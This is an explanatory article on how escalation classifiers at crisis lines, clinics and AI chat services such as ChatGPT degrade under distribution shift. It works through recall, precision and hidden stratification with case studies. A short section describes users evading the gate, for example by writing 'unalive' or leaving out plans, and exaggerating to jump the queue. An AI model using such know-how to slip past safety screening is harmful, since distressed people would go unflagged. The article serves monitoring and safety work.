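# Distribution shift in classifiers that escalate messages, and how to detect it after deployment

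## What an escalation gate does and how its errors are counted

Crisis lines, clinics, online platforms and AI chat services receive more messages than trained people can read closely, and a small share of them need urgent attention. Some services pick out the urgent messages with an *escalation gate*. A gate consists of a classifier (a program that turns the text of a message into a number) and a cut-off on that number. Messages above the cut-off go to a person or a stronger AI system, and the rest are handled as usual.

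Developers tune a gate on past messages. After deployment, people begin to write about different topics or use different wording, and a gate that worked well in its first month can let dangerous messages through in its tenth without any visible error. Statisticians call this difference between the tuning messages and the messages that now arrive *distribution shift*. It is hard to detect mainly because, in most services, nobody reads the messages that the gate lets through.

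### One message through the gate

Suppose a texter writes to a crisis line: "I feel awful. I feel like just driving off the bridge." The classifier gives the text a *score*, say 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means a closer resemblance to past messages that turned out to be urgent. The service has set a *threshold* of, say, 0.60. Since 0.91 is higher, the message moves to the front of the queue. With a score of 0.40 it would have waited its turn. (A score of 0.91 need not mean a 91% chance of danger. Many classifiers produce numbers that only rank messages.)

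The example message is a paraphrase from Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, which describes how the organisation built its own gate. Its volunteer counselors answer people in crisis by text message. When the service opened in 2013, staff listed 50 words they expected from people in danger, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". Any conversation whose opening messages contained one of these words went to the top of the queue. This is about the simplest gate possible, with a score of one or zero, and it made errors in both directions. It sent "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" to the top of the queue but missed "I am walking towards the bridge", which contains none of the 50 words.

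Crisis Text Line then replaced the list with a trained classifier. Its developers took the first few messages of past conversations and the counselors' later judgments of whether each texter had been at high risk. They computed the pointwise mutual information between each word or short phrase and those judgments. For a phrase *w* and an outcome *c*, this is log[*p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*c*))], which is positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Phrases associated with high risk moved a new conversation up the queue, whether or not anyone would have thought to list them.

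A *high-risk message* is one that should be escalated under the service's written policy, so whether an escalation was correct depends on that policy. Some policies are stricter than others. Crisis Text Line considers a texter to be at imminent risk when the person has suicidal thoughts, a specific plan, access to the means and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. OpenAI uses a looser test to decide whether to tell the police about a threat to others. It explained in *Our commitment to community safety* that its criteria are flexible because a user may be dangerous without stating the target, means and timing.

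Setting the threshold is a separate decision from building the classifier, and it means weighing the harm of missed messages against the harm of false alarms. A developer of CMD-1, a detector of crisis messages for clinical use, told Medical Xpress (2024) that the clinical teams who use such a model should set the threshold, rather than its builders.

### Counting errors over a month

If a service receives 1,000,000 messages in a month and 5,000 of them are high-risk, the *prevalence*, or share of all messages that are high-risk, is 0.5%. The gate escalates 4,750 of the 5,000, a share of 0.95, which is its *recall* (medical papers call this sensitivity). The gate also escalates 19,900 of the 995,000 ordinary messages, so its *false-positive rate* is 0.02. Medical papers tend to report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The 250 high-risk messages that stay in the ordinary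 queue are *misses*.

| Baseline month | Escalated | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,650 | 975,350 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers therefore open 24,650 messages, a little over 800 a day, and find that 4,750 of them are high-risk. *Precision*, the share of escalated messages that are high-risk, is 19.3%. Four out of five escalations are wrong, which sounds like a bad gate, but most of the effect comes from prevalence. Ordinary messages outnumber high-risk ones by 199 to 1, so even 2% of the ordinary messages is a bigger pile than 95% of the high-risk ones. With prevalence π, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

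precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Recall and the false-positive rate each measure how often the gate escalates messages of one class. Precision also depends on how common the high-risk class is, so it can change even when the other two rates stay the same.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the gate sorts correctly, is close to useless here. The gate in the example has an accuracy of 98.0%, but a gate that never escalated anything would reach 99.5% while missing all 5,000 messages that should be escalated.

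Lowering the threshold raises recall but takes more of the reviewers' time. Suppose a lower threshold raised recall to 0.98 and the false-positive rate to 0.05. Misses would fall from 250 to 100, and the number of escalated messages would grow from 24,650 to 54,650. Reviewers would open 30,000 more messages to find 150 more people in danger, or 200 messages for each person. A crisis line might well accept the extra work if it had the staff.

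### What the developers have published

Crisis Text Line reported that the classifier that replaced the word list was 90.2% accurate on a sample of more than 45,000 new conversations, with 52% fewer false positives than the word list and a 13% lower miss rate. It did not report what share of those conversations were high-risk. If one in ten were, a gate that escalated nobody would have been 90% accurate. It also did not report the word list's miss rate, so the 13% relative fall could mean a drop from 40% to about 35% or from 10% to 8.7%.

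A later version, an ensemble of deep neural networks, was running by December 2017. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that the model's recall was 86% for people at severe imminent risk, and that the organisation could now answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. It gives no false-positive rate, and the 86% is hard to judge without one, since a gate that sent everybody to the front of the queue would reach 100% without prioritising anyone. Crisis Text Line also told Caring Magazine that it could identify over 80% of texters with suicidal ideation, but they are a wider group than people at imminent risk, so the two figures do not measure progress on one task. All of these numbers are old and come from the organisation itself. The gate appears to have stayed in use. In Crisis Now's *Crisis Jam Chat Transcript* (2023), the written chat of an online meeting, a participant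 speaking for Crisis Text Line described machine learning that still put the highest-risk texters first.

Unlike Crisis Text Line's gate, which leads to a counselor, ChatGPT's leads to another model. OpenAI already had a router, a component that picks which model answers. On 2 September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon use the router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it replies.

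The destination changed within about a month. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, on 3 October 2025 and judged that it now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending distressed users of non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant. In December 2025 OpenAI also stopped automatically switching users on its free and low-cost Go plans to reasoning models. It presented this change as a matter of user choice and did not mention distress, so it is unclear whether any of the safety routing ended too.

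OpenAI has published more about how rare high-risk messages are than about its router. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 500 and 100 messages in a million, with some overlap. The baseline month, with 5,000, has a much higher share of high-risk messages than ChatGPT's traffic. If the same gate, with recall 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, received a million messages of which 500 were high-risk, it would escalate 20,465. Of those, 475 would be high-risk, a precision of 2.3%.

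Rarity also makes prevalence hard to measure. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.02 flags about 2% of all messages, forty times the 0.05% that OpenAI was trying to estimate, so the flag rate can't serve as an estimate of prevalence. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might change materially as its methods matured, and acknowledged that useful recall requires accepting some false positives.

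The documents OpenAI published with these changes give neither recall nor a false-positive rate for the router. The scores they do include measure the quality of the model's answers. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable responses on a mental-health test rose from 0.273 to 0.926 between the August and October versions of the default model. OpenAI built the test from cases its earlier models had handled badly, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A high score is a good sign for users whose messages the gate has escalated, but it does not measure how many distressed users the gate misses.

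### A message, a conversation or an account

The two services' gates score different units of text. Crisis Text Line's classifier scored only the opening of a conversation (the first three messages, according to what the organisation told Caring Magazine), because it ordered a queue of people who had not yet spoken to anyone. In 2017 the organisation still listed updating risk during a conversation as future work. ChatGPT's router instead works message by message, and the switch to another model is temporary, according to a September 2025 statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). OpenAI had also said that the router chooses by the context of the conversation. Together, these statements suggest that the router makes one decision per message and that earlier messages are among its inputs, although OpenAI has not said exactly what those inputs are.

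OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request can look ordinary on its own but alarming after earlier signs of distress, which may be in a different conversation. To address this, OpenAI used *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier warning signs that a model writes and the system keeps for a limited time. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% on long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Again, this figure measures responses and provides little evidence about detection.

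Some of OpenAI's gates send conversations to human reviewers. Under its Trusted Contact feature, automated monitoring picks out a conversation about self-harm, and a small trained team reviews it. Alerts to parents of teenage users also rely on automated detection followed by trained reviewers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, describes outside tests of these parental alerts. Testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, and none produced an alert. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute inferred that accumulated history drives the alerts and severity does not. That is a reasonable guess, but a tester who sees no alert cannot tell whether the classifier missed the message or a reviewer read it and decided not to alert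 the parent.

Error counts also depend on whether the unit is a message or a conversation. If a person sends five high-risk messages and the gate escalates only the fifth, recall is 20% by message and 100% by conversation. Both measures are defensible, but recall by message better reflects how long the person waited. The baseline month's errors are counted by message.

### Which messages get a label

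A *label* is someone's judgment, under the policy, of whether a message is high-risk or ordinary, and it is treated as the correct answer. In the baseline month, reviewers open the 24,650 escalated messages as part of their work, and each verdict becomes a label. Nobody opens any of the other 975,350 unless the service pays for an audit, a review of messages that staff choose by a stated sampling rule.

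Because staff open only the escalated messages, the service can calculate some measures but not others. It can calculate precision from the escalated messages alone. It can also closely estimate the false-positive rate, because it knows its 19,900 false positives, and nearly all messages are ordinary, so a few hundred unknown misses barely change the fraction. It cannot calculate recall, because the denominator includes the 250 misses, which are scattered among the unopened messages at a rate of about 1 in 3,900. From the escalated messages alone, staff could not tell whether there were 250 misses or 2,500.

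Crisis Text Line can find its gate's misses more easily than most, because the gate only changes the order of the queue. A texter with a low score still reaches a counselor eventually, and the counselor's survey afterwards reveals some of the misses. Texters who give up waiting presumably don't get a label, and they may be the ones who matter most. Errors are harder to count for a router like ChatGPT's, because the model that receives an escalated message answers it without judging whether it needed escalation. Even escalated messages therefore stay unlabelled until a person or a model reviews them.

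### Four kinds of shift

Write *x* for the text of a message and *y* for its correct label, with *y* = 1 for high-risk and *y* = 0 for ordinary. The traffic of any period has a joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of each combination of text and label. Distribution shift means that *p*(*x*, *y*) in current use differs from *p*(*x*, *y*) in the data on which developers built the gate. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

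*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*),

and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

In *label shift*, *p*(*y*) changes and *p*(*x* | *y*) does not. For example, after a disaster, high-risk messages of every kind, including "I just want to take my life", might double in number while their wording stays the same. Recall depends only on the texts of high-risk messages, and the false-positive rate only on the texts of ordinary ones, so neither rate changes. But when high-risk messages double from 5,000 to 10,000 in a million, the gate misses 500 of them instead of 250, and precision rises from 19.3% to 32.4%.

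In *covariate shift*, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, a crisis line might start working with bereavement charities and receive many more messages like "I lost a friend to suicide two months ago". The correct label for these messages is still "ordinary" under an imminent-risk policy. If the classifier tends to score them high, as the old list of 50 words would have done, the false-positive rate goes up.

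*Concept shift* is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), meaning that the same text now has a different correct label. The service may cause this itself by changing its policy. The Youth AI Safety Institute recorded that OpenAI added parental notifications about eating disorders when it launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. When a policy is widened in this way, the correct label for "I haven't eaten since Sunday" can change immediately from ordinary to high-risk, but a gate tuned under the old policy still gives the message the same low score.

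The remaining case is a *new kind of message*, a type of high-risk message that was absent or nearly absent from the data used to build the gate. Suppose developers tuned a gate on the language of suicide and self-harm, and a user writes, "The chatbot says I'm cured, so I've stopped taking my heart pills." This message is high-risk under a policy that covers any danger to life. But the classifier has no similar past examples, so its score is a guess based on whatever the text most resembles, perhaps ordinary talk about prescriptions.

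This could count as covariate shift, because reviewers would have given the message the same label a year earlier if anyone had sent it. But the usual correction for covariate shift fails here because it gives extra weight to old messages that resemble the new traffic, and there are none. Corrections for label shift also fail, because they work only if high-risk messages still look the way they used to.

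## How and why the mix of messages changes

### New users and new languages

Growth is often the first thing to change the messages a service receives. Crisis Text Line opened in Chicago and El Paso in August 2013, and within four months texts were arriving from all 295 area codes in the United States, according to an interview with two of its staff in Caring's *A text for help*. People from a new region or age group bring their own topics and slang, which is covariate shift. If they are also in danger more often than existing users, prevalence rises too.

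A new language is harder, because the gate's tuning data may contain almost no examples of it. Suppose Spanish messages grow to 2% of the example service's traffic (the share from a new source is called the *mixing rate*), and the gate escalates only 60% of the high-risk ones. At the usual prevalence of 0.5%, 100 of these 20,000 messages are high-risk and the gate misses 40. Yet misses across the whole service rise only from 250 to 285, and overall recall falls from 95% to 94.3%. When Crisis Text Line was planning to expand abroad, it asked how to tune its model to culturally specific words, but had no answer at the time. This kind of change takes months when it happens by word of mouth, but a launch in a new country can cause it in a day.

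### Seasons and news events

Some changes recur. Crisis Text Line, for example, has a peak between midnight and 6 a.m. If people who write at night are in danger more often, prevalence rises every night and falls every morning, which is label shift on a daily cycle. School terms and holidays may produce slower cycles. If a gate was tuned only on summer messages, the first exam season after deployment will be a shift from its tuning data, even if the service has handled many exam seasons before.

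News or a viral post can change the traffic within hours. On the evening of 1 December 2017, a viral Instagram post brought Crisis Text Line a record number of texters, though the service didn't say how many. Its chief data scientist told Caring that volume had quadrupled in the two days after the US election of November 2016, and that high-risk texters still got a reply in 39 seconds on average. That average presumably covers only the texters the gate had flagged, so it doesn't show how many high-risk texters the gate missed.

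Neither account gives the share of high-risk messages during the surge, so we can't tell what kind of shift took place. In the example service, a fourfold surge would mean about 133,000 messages a day instead of 33,000. If the extra 100,000 came mostly from worried people in no danger, and 0.1% of those messages were high-risk, overall prevalence would fall from 0.5% to 0.2%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, reviewers would open about 2,900 messages a day instead of 820, and precision would drop from 19.3% to 8.7%. If the extra texters were in danger as often as everyone else, the mix would not change, and reviewers would open 3,300 messages a day at the old precision. A real election probably also changes what people write about, which adds some covariate shift.

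News events can also create new kinds of message. In *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023) counted hateful hashtags on Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, the attack on the US Capitol and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. They used an algorithm to find when the counts changed, then matched those dates to news events by hand. Each wave of hate built up, peaked and declined. Anti-Asian hashtags peaked in February and March 2020, and hashtags attacking people over masks peaked between June and October. The waves brought new targets ("antimaskers") and new insults ("maskhole").

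Four commercial moderation tools found only 15% to 31% of the hateful tweets in a labelled sample from these waves. Vishwamitra and colleagues did not run the tools on older hate in the same test, so we don't know how much of the failure is due to the hate being new. They estimate that collecting examples, labelling them and retraining a model takes months, by which time a short wave may be over.

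### New words for old risks

People also find new words for dangers that have not changed, which is covariate shift. Hate-speech classifiers lose accuracy sharply on text written long after their training data, according to research reviewed in *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hateful terms covering more than a century. When an old word gains a new meaning, the change is closer to concept shift. In Britain, "gammon" means ham but is now also a political insult, so "what a load of gammon" might deserve a different label than it once did.

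*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how new words affect 20 models' judgments of whether a sentence is hateful. It used 341 pairs of sentences, in which the second sentence replaced one word with a recently coined word of the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its answer in 9.4% of the pairs, and six models did so in more than 10%. These figures count changes in either direction, so they are not miss rates, but they show that replacing a single word can move a message across the threshold even when its meaning stays the same.

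Vocabulary usually changes over months or years, but it can change in weeks when everyone needs a word for the same event, as happened with COVID-19.

### Changes the service makes itself

Product changes can prompt new requests. If a clinic's chat service adds a button for repeat prescriptions, messages about stopping heart pills may start arriving the same afternoon. This is covariate shift, and some of the messages may belong to a new high-risk category. A launch can also combine several causes of shift, as when OpenAI paired its version of ChatGPT for teenagers with wider parental notifications.

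A change in how an organisation collects text can look like a change in how people write. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measured the mix of subjects in three large collections of web pages, year by year, and found the sharpest change in 2017. That year Common Crawl, which gathers the pages, widened its coverage, and the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A service can more easily tell when a shift might come from its own changes, because it knows its release dates.

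Changes to the escalation policy cause concept shift from the day they take effect. A service can also change its policy unintentionally if reviewers under pressure start applying a stricter standard than the written one. This kind of change is slower, and the records don't show when it began.

### Users who adapt to the gate

Users who know or suspect that a classifier screens their messages can change how they write. Someone who fears a call to the police may leave out their plan and its timing, or write "unalive" instead of "kill", which leads to more missed cases. Others may exaggerate to get a faster reply, which adds false positives.

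The kind of shift depends on what the label describes. Crisis Text Line's counselors judged the texter's actual risk after the conversation. If people in no danger start writing "I have a plan" to jump the queue, those words indicate a lower chance of danger than before, which is concept shift even though no policy has changed. For a service that labels the text alone, the same change in behavior is covariate shift. Either can happen within days where users trade advice in public, and may never happen where nobody knows about the classifier.

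Retraining a classifier on posts written to fool it does not necessarily prepare it for ordinary changes in messages. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested four successive versions of a hate-speech classifier that developers had retrained this way. On Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, the first version had an average score of 0.598, and the later three had 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592.

### Training on one period and testing on the next

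If labeled messages have dates, researchers can measure the combined effect of these causes by training a classifier on messages from one period and testing it on messages from a later one. Many published tests instead use a random sample of the messages. The test messages then come from the same weeks as the training messages, which makes the classifier look better than it will be in use.

Most of these experiments report *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). F1 includes precision, so it changes with prevalence. In the baseline month, the gate has an F1 of 0.32. If high-risk messages double and both error rates stay the same, its F1 rises to 0.48 even though the gate has not improved.

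*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) used 256,173 reader comments sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had read every comment before publication and rejected 6.5% of them, so the data include the labels that an escalation gate's operator usually lacks. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments drawn from the whole period. When tested on comments from the last eight months that neither had been trained on, the first had an F1 of 0.590 and the second 0.632.

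| Month tested | F1, first-year training | F1, whole-period training | Recall, first-year training | Recall, whole-period training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.661 | 0.693 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.659 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.651 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.603 | 0.677 |
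| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.648 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.613 | 0.665 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.605 | 0.666 |

These figures appear to be averages of the scores for accepted and rejected comments, because in several months F1 is lower than both precision and recall, which is impossible for a single class. Guessing would give an average recall of 0.5, so the first classifier's fall from 0.661 to 0.605 removed about a third of its advantage over guessing.

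The drop in the F1 columns overstates the effect of old training data, because the second classifier's F1 also fell, even though a third of its training comments came from the test months. The later comments may have been harder to classify, or the share of rejected comments may have changed, since the team balanced the two classes over the whole dataset and not month by month. The gap in F1 between the two classifiers is a better measure of the effect. It was 0.010 in January 2020 and 0.117 in March, when the pandemic became a common topic in the comments. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February and 3,019 times in March and April.

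Justen and colleagues also split the data into five four-month periods and trained a classifier on each. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when they tested these classifiers on later periods, but little or not at all on earlier ones, perhaps because news coverage keeps its old vocabulary while adding new words. Their classifiers relied on the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, which makes them especially vulnerable to new vocabulary. But the team also cites a test on Italian tweets in which BERT, an early neural language model, lost 0.227 in F1 over six months.

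A classifier does not always lose more performance over a longer period. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination*, compared random and chronological splits on several sets of tweets about vaccines. On a set from November and December 2020, BERT's F1 was 79.2 with the random split and 63.3 with the chronological one. On a set that ran from November 2020 to April 2022, the difference was only about two points. Part of the larger gap may be an artefact, because the researchers found nearly identical tweets on both sides of some random splits. Even so, performance seems to have dropped more over the few weeks around the first vaccine announcements than over the year and a half covered by the longer set.

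### A rebound before a sharp fall

The clearest example of uneven change is in Müller and Salathé (2020), *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*. They collected English tweets about vaccination from July 2017 to October 2020, and annotators labelled 11,893 of them as positive, neutral or negative towards vaccines. The researchers divided these into 13 bins of 90 days and drew 400 texts from each bin for training and 150 for evaluation. They trained each model on four consecutive bins, or 1,600 texts, then tested it on the last of those bins and on every later one. They repeated the procedure 50 times with new draws.

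The first model soon lost 5% to 10% of its initial score. In autumn 2019 the models returned to their starting level, and some scored 5% above it. In early 2020 they fell by about 20%, which is large enough to take seriously. The early loss is the least certain of these changes. The first model started with an F1 of only 0.42, so a 5% loss is about two points, while the sampling error for a single draw of 150 texts is around four points. Repeated draws reduce this error but can't remove it, because they come from the same 900 or so labelled tweets per bin.

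The models lost a little more than 20% over three years, an average of about 7% a year, but most of the loss came within ten months. A team that extrapolated the early loss would have expected 2019 to be worse than it was. A team that checked its model in autumn 2019 would have found that it performed as well as when it was new, and might have cancelled the next round of labelling just before the steepest drop. A team that set its retraining schedule by the yearly average would have retrained more often than necessary in 2019 and not often enough in 2020.

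Older models generally scored below newer ones throughout the study, even during the rebound in autumn 2019, when the tweets were apparently easier to classify. A model's score depends both on how hard the current messages are to classify and on how much they differ from its training data. To separate these two effects, a team needs to compare the old model with a freshly trained one, as in the German study.

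A model left unchanged after August 2018 largely missed the later decline in vaccine sentiment. By the end, it put average sentiment 0.3 points higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, than a model retrained every 90 days did. The loss in performance was concentrated in the negative class, the anti-vaccine tweets that a health agency would most want to find.

Old topics can also return. In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on Chinese rumours from the platform Weibo. Its accuracy was 92% on a random split, 74% when it was trained on earlier rumours and tested on later ones, and 90% when that order was reversed. They suggest that some rumours recur. If so, deleting old training messages to make room for new ones could make a classifier less accurate when old topics return.

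### Whether newer models lose less

In recent experiments, classifiers still get worse when nobody updates them. *From Competition to Collaboration*, published in 2026, describes a BERT classifier that predicts engagement with questions on the forum network Stack Exchange. When it was trained only once, its performance gradually declined over 52 weeks, while periodic retraining kept it much more stable.

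Large language models also appear to perform worse over time, even though they have learned far more words and can classify messages from instructions alone. When Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.762 to 0.603 and the older GPT-3.5's from 0.685 to 0.525. GPT-4o scored higher in every year, but its score fell by about as much. The researchers attribute the general decline to models relying on outdated associations between words.

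A change in prevalence explains most of this decline in F1. FLAN-T5-small, one of the weakest models tested, labelled essentially every post as non-hateful. If the share of non-hateful posts is *q*, a model that always answers "non-hateful" has an F1 of 2*q*/(1 + *q*) on that class. FLAN-T5-small's scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 therefore imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. Combining these shares with GPT-4o's scores on the two classes gives a recall of about 0.81 in both years and a false-positive rate that rose from about 0.31 to 0.36. GPT-3.5's recall rose. So neither model became worse at finding hateful posts, which is a good reason to be wary of any decline reported only in F1. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, later than every post in the test, so the experiment does not test how it would handle messages from after its training.

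*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) tested models on 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. A version of Llama 3 trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had a recall of 86% for 2022 and 52% for 2013. The recall of GPT-5, which got no training examples, fell less, from 88% to 66%. But this test runs backward in time, and the early tweets were difficult for all the models. Even a version of Llama 3 trained on tweets from all ten years had an F1 of only 64 for 2013, compared with 58 for the version trained on recent tweets. The age of the training data therefore accounts for only six points of the gap of about 30 between 2013 and 2022.

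Newer models show no consistent advantage in tests on other tasks. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, on dated questions. On later questions, both were worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about the news. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether nine language models could tell if a citation was genuine. Four of them, including GPT-5.1, had false-positive rates 35 to 62 percentage points higher on papers that probably appeared after their training. The loss is probably smaller for messages about distress, because checking citations depends on knowing which papers exist. But a gate could make a similar error when a message mentions a new drug or app. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises earlier work in which newer models were more capable but often degraded faster on future-oriented tasks.

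Newer models tend to start from a higher score, which may matter more to a service than a slower decline. None of these tests used messages to a crisis line or clinic, and few tested a current model on text written after its training data ended. The evidence is too limited to justify skipping dated tests just because a service's gate uses a recent model.

Training a classifier on recent labels improves its accuracy on new cases. Thomas and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to sort software vulnerabilities by cause, using the same number of expert labels either from all earlier years or from the latest year alone. Training on the latest year's labels raised accuracy on the following year's cases by an average of 2.63 percentage points. Test results also become less reliable as they get older. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets with dated entries, the error in predicting a model's next score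 from an earlier one grew with each additional year between them.

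## Why a gate tuned on past messages misses new risks unnoticed

Developers choose a threshold by running the classifier on a labelled sample of old messages and counting the misses and false positives that each possible threshold would have produced. Some teams then pick the highest threshold that reaches a target recall. If the sample contains 2,000 high-risk messages and the target is 95%, they set the threshold just below the 1,900th-highest score among those messages.

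Other teams assign a weight to each kind of error. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, did this for CMD-1, a crisis detector for clinical use. They asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many ordinary messages they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and the team settled on 20. If a message has probability *p* of being a crisis, the expected loss is 20*p* for leaving it in the queue and 1 − *p* for escalating it, so escalation is better whenever *p* is above 1/21, or 0.048. They report using a threshold of 0.01, presumably because the classifier's scores were not accurate probabilities.

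With either method, the threshold depends on which kinds of high-risk message are in the sample and how common each one is. A kind that is missing from the sample has no effect on the threshold, however dangerous it is.

### Recall on each kind of message

Suppose high-risk messages fall into several kinds. Kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of them, and the gate's recall on that kind is *r*ₖ. Overall recall is the weighted average

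*r* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ,

where the sum runs over all kinds and the shares add up to 1. A kind that is rare in the test sample barely affects the total, even if the gate misses nearly all of it.

Medical researchers call this problem *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays. Its overall recall was 0.981. Recall was 0.997 on one common type, which made up half of the 643 fractures, and 0.900 on the 38 fractures that a radiologist described as subtle. The model missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general, but only 6% of the fractures were subtle.

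The rare kind can also be the most dangerous. The same team tested a classifier for collapsed lungs using *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The overall AUC was 0.87, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had already been treated with a chest drain. AUC was 0.94 for the treated patients and 0.77 for the untreated ones, whose lives were at risk.

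Text classifiers have similar gaps. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models, classifiers that check the messages going into and out of a chatbot. Their average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, two categories taken from Instagram's rules. One reason is that developers usually train classifiers to minimise average error. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that this can produce arbitrarily poor performance on kinds of examples that are rare in the training set.

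### A thousand messages of a new kind

Suppose that in a later month, 1,000 of the example service's million messages are like the earlier one about stopping heart pills. The gate escalates 10% of these and performs as before on everything else. Overall recall falls to (5,000/6,000) × 0.95 + (1,000/6,000) × 0.10 = 0.808.

| | Baseline month | Changed month | Known to the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
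| High-risk messages | 5,000 | 6,000 | No |
| Misses | 250 | 1,150 | No |
| Recall | 95.0% | 80.8% | No |
| Escalations | 24,650 | 24,730 | Yes |
| Escalations per day | 822 | 824 | Yes |
| Confirmed high-risk | 4,750 | 4,850 | Yes |
| False positives | 19,900 | 19,880 | Yes |
| Precision | 19.3% | 19.6% | Yes |

Misses have more than quadrupled, but nothing the service can see looks wrong. Escalations rise by only about 80, because the gate escalates 100 of the new messages and would have escalated about 20 of the 1,000 ordinary messages they replaced. If each message had an independent 2.465% chance of escalation, the monthly total would have a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.02465 × 0.97535), or about 155. The rise is about half of that, and real traffic varies more because of holidays and news. Escalations would rise by two standard deviations only if the service received almost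 3,900 of the new messages in a month, and it would then miss more than 3,700 high-risk messages that month.

Precision goes up slightly, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement, and the 100 extra confirmed cases look like a slightly busier month. Precision can't fall when high-risk messages replace ordinary ones and the gate stays the same, because the number of correct escalations can't fall and the number of false positives can't rise. Even if the gate missed all 1,000 new messages, precision would rise from 19.27% to 19.29%.

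The average score is no more helpful, because the new messages are only 0.1% of the traffic. Even if each one scored 0.3 higher than the message it replaced, the average would rise by only 0.0003. Tests that compare the whole distribution of scores are more sensitive, but they can also miss the new messages, because most of them score low, as ordinary messages do.

A real system can also have good precision and poor recall together. The social network Bluesky publishes the labels its moderation service gives to posts. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 1,000 posts that the service had labelled as harmful, and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. Their sample had about equal numbers from each category. Weighting the categories by how often Bluesky used them would raise precision to about 95%, because most of Bluesky's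 labels were for pornography, where they found no errors.

They then read 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network and judged 27 to be harmful. Bluesky had labelled 6 of these, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts the estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 42%), but even the top of that range is far below the precision. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 10 harmful posts in categories that it mostly labels automatically, and none of the other 17, which were of kinds that moderators usually see only after a user reports them.

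### Confident scores for unfamiliar text

A classifier's score measures which class a message resembles more, not how many similar messages were in the training data. An unfamiliar message can therefore score far below the threshold, and people who check only the borderline cases will miss it.

CMD-1 uses logistic regression, which adds up the weights of the words and phrases in a message, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total *s* into a score of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A word that never appeared in training has no weight. If a message contains only such words, *s* equals *b*, which is usually well below zero when high-risk messages are rare in the training data. With *b* = −5, the score is 0.007, the same as for a message with strong evidence that it is ordinary. In the message about heart pills, the familiar words would probably be "pills" and "taking", which mostly appear in routine refill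 requests and push the score down further.

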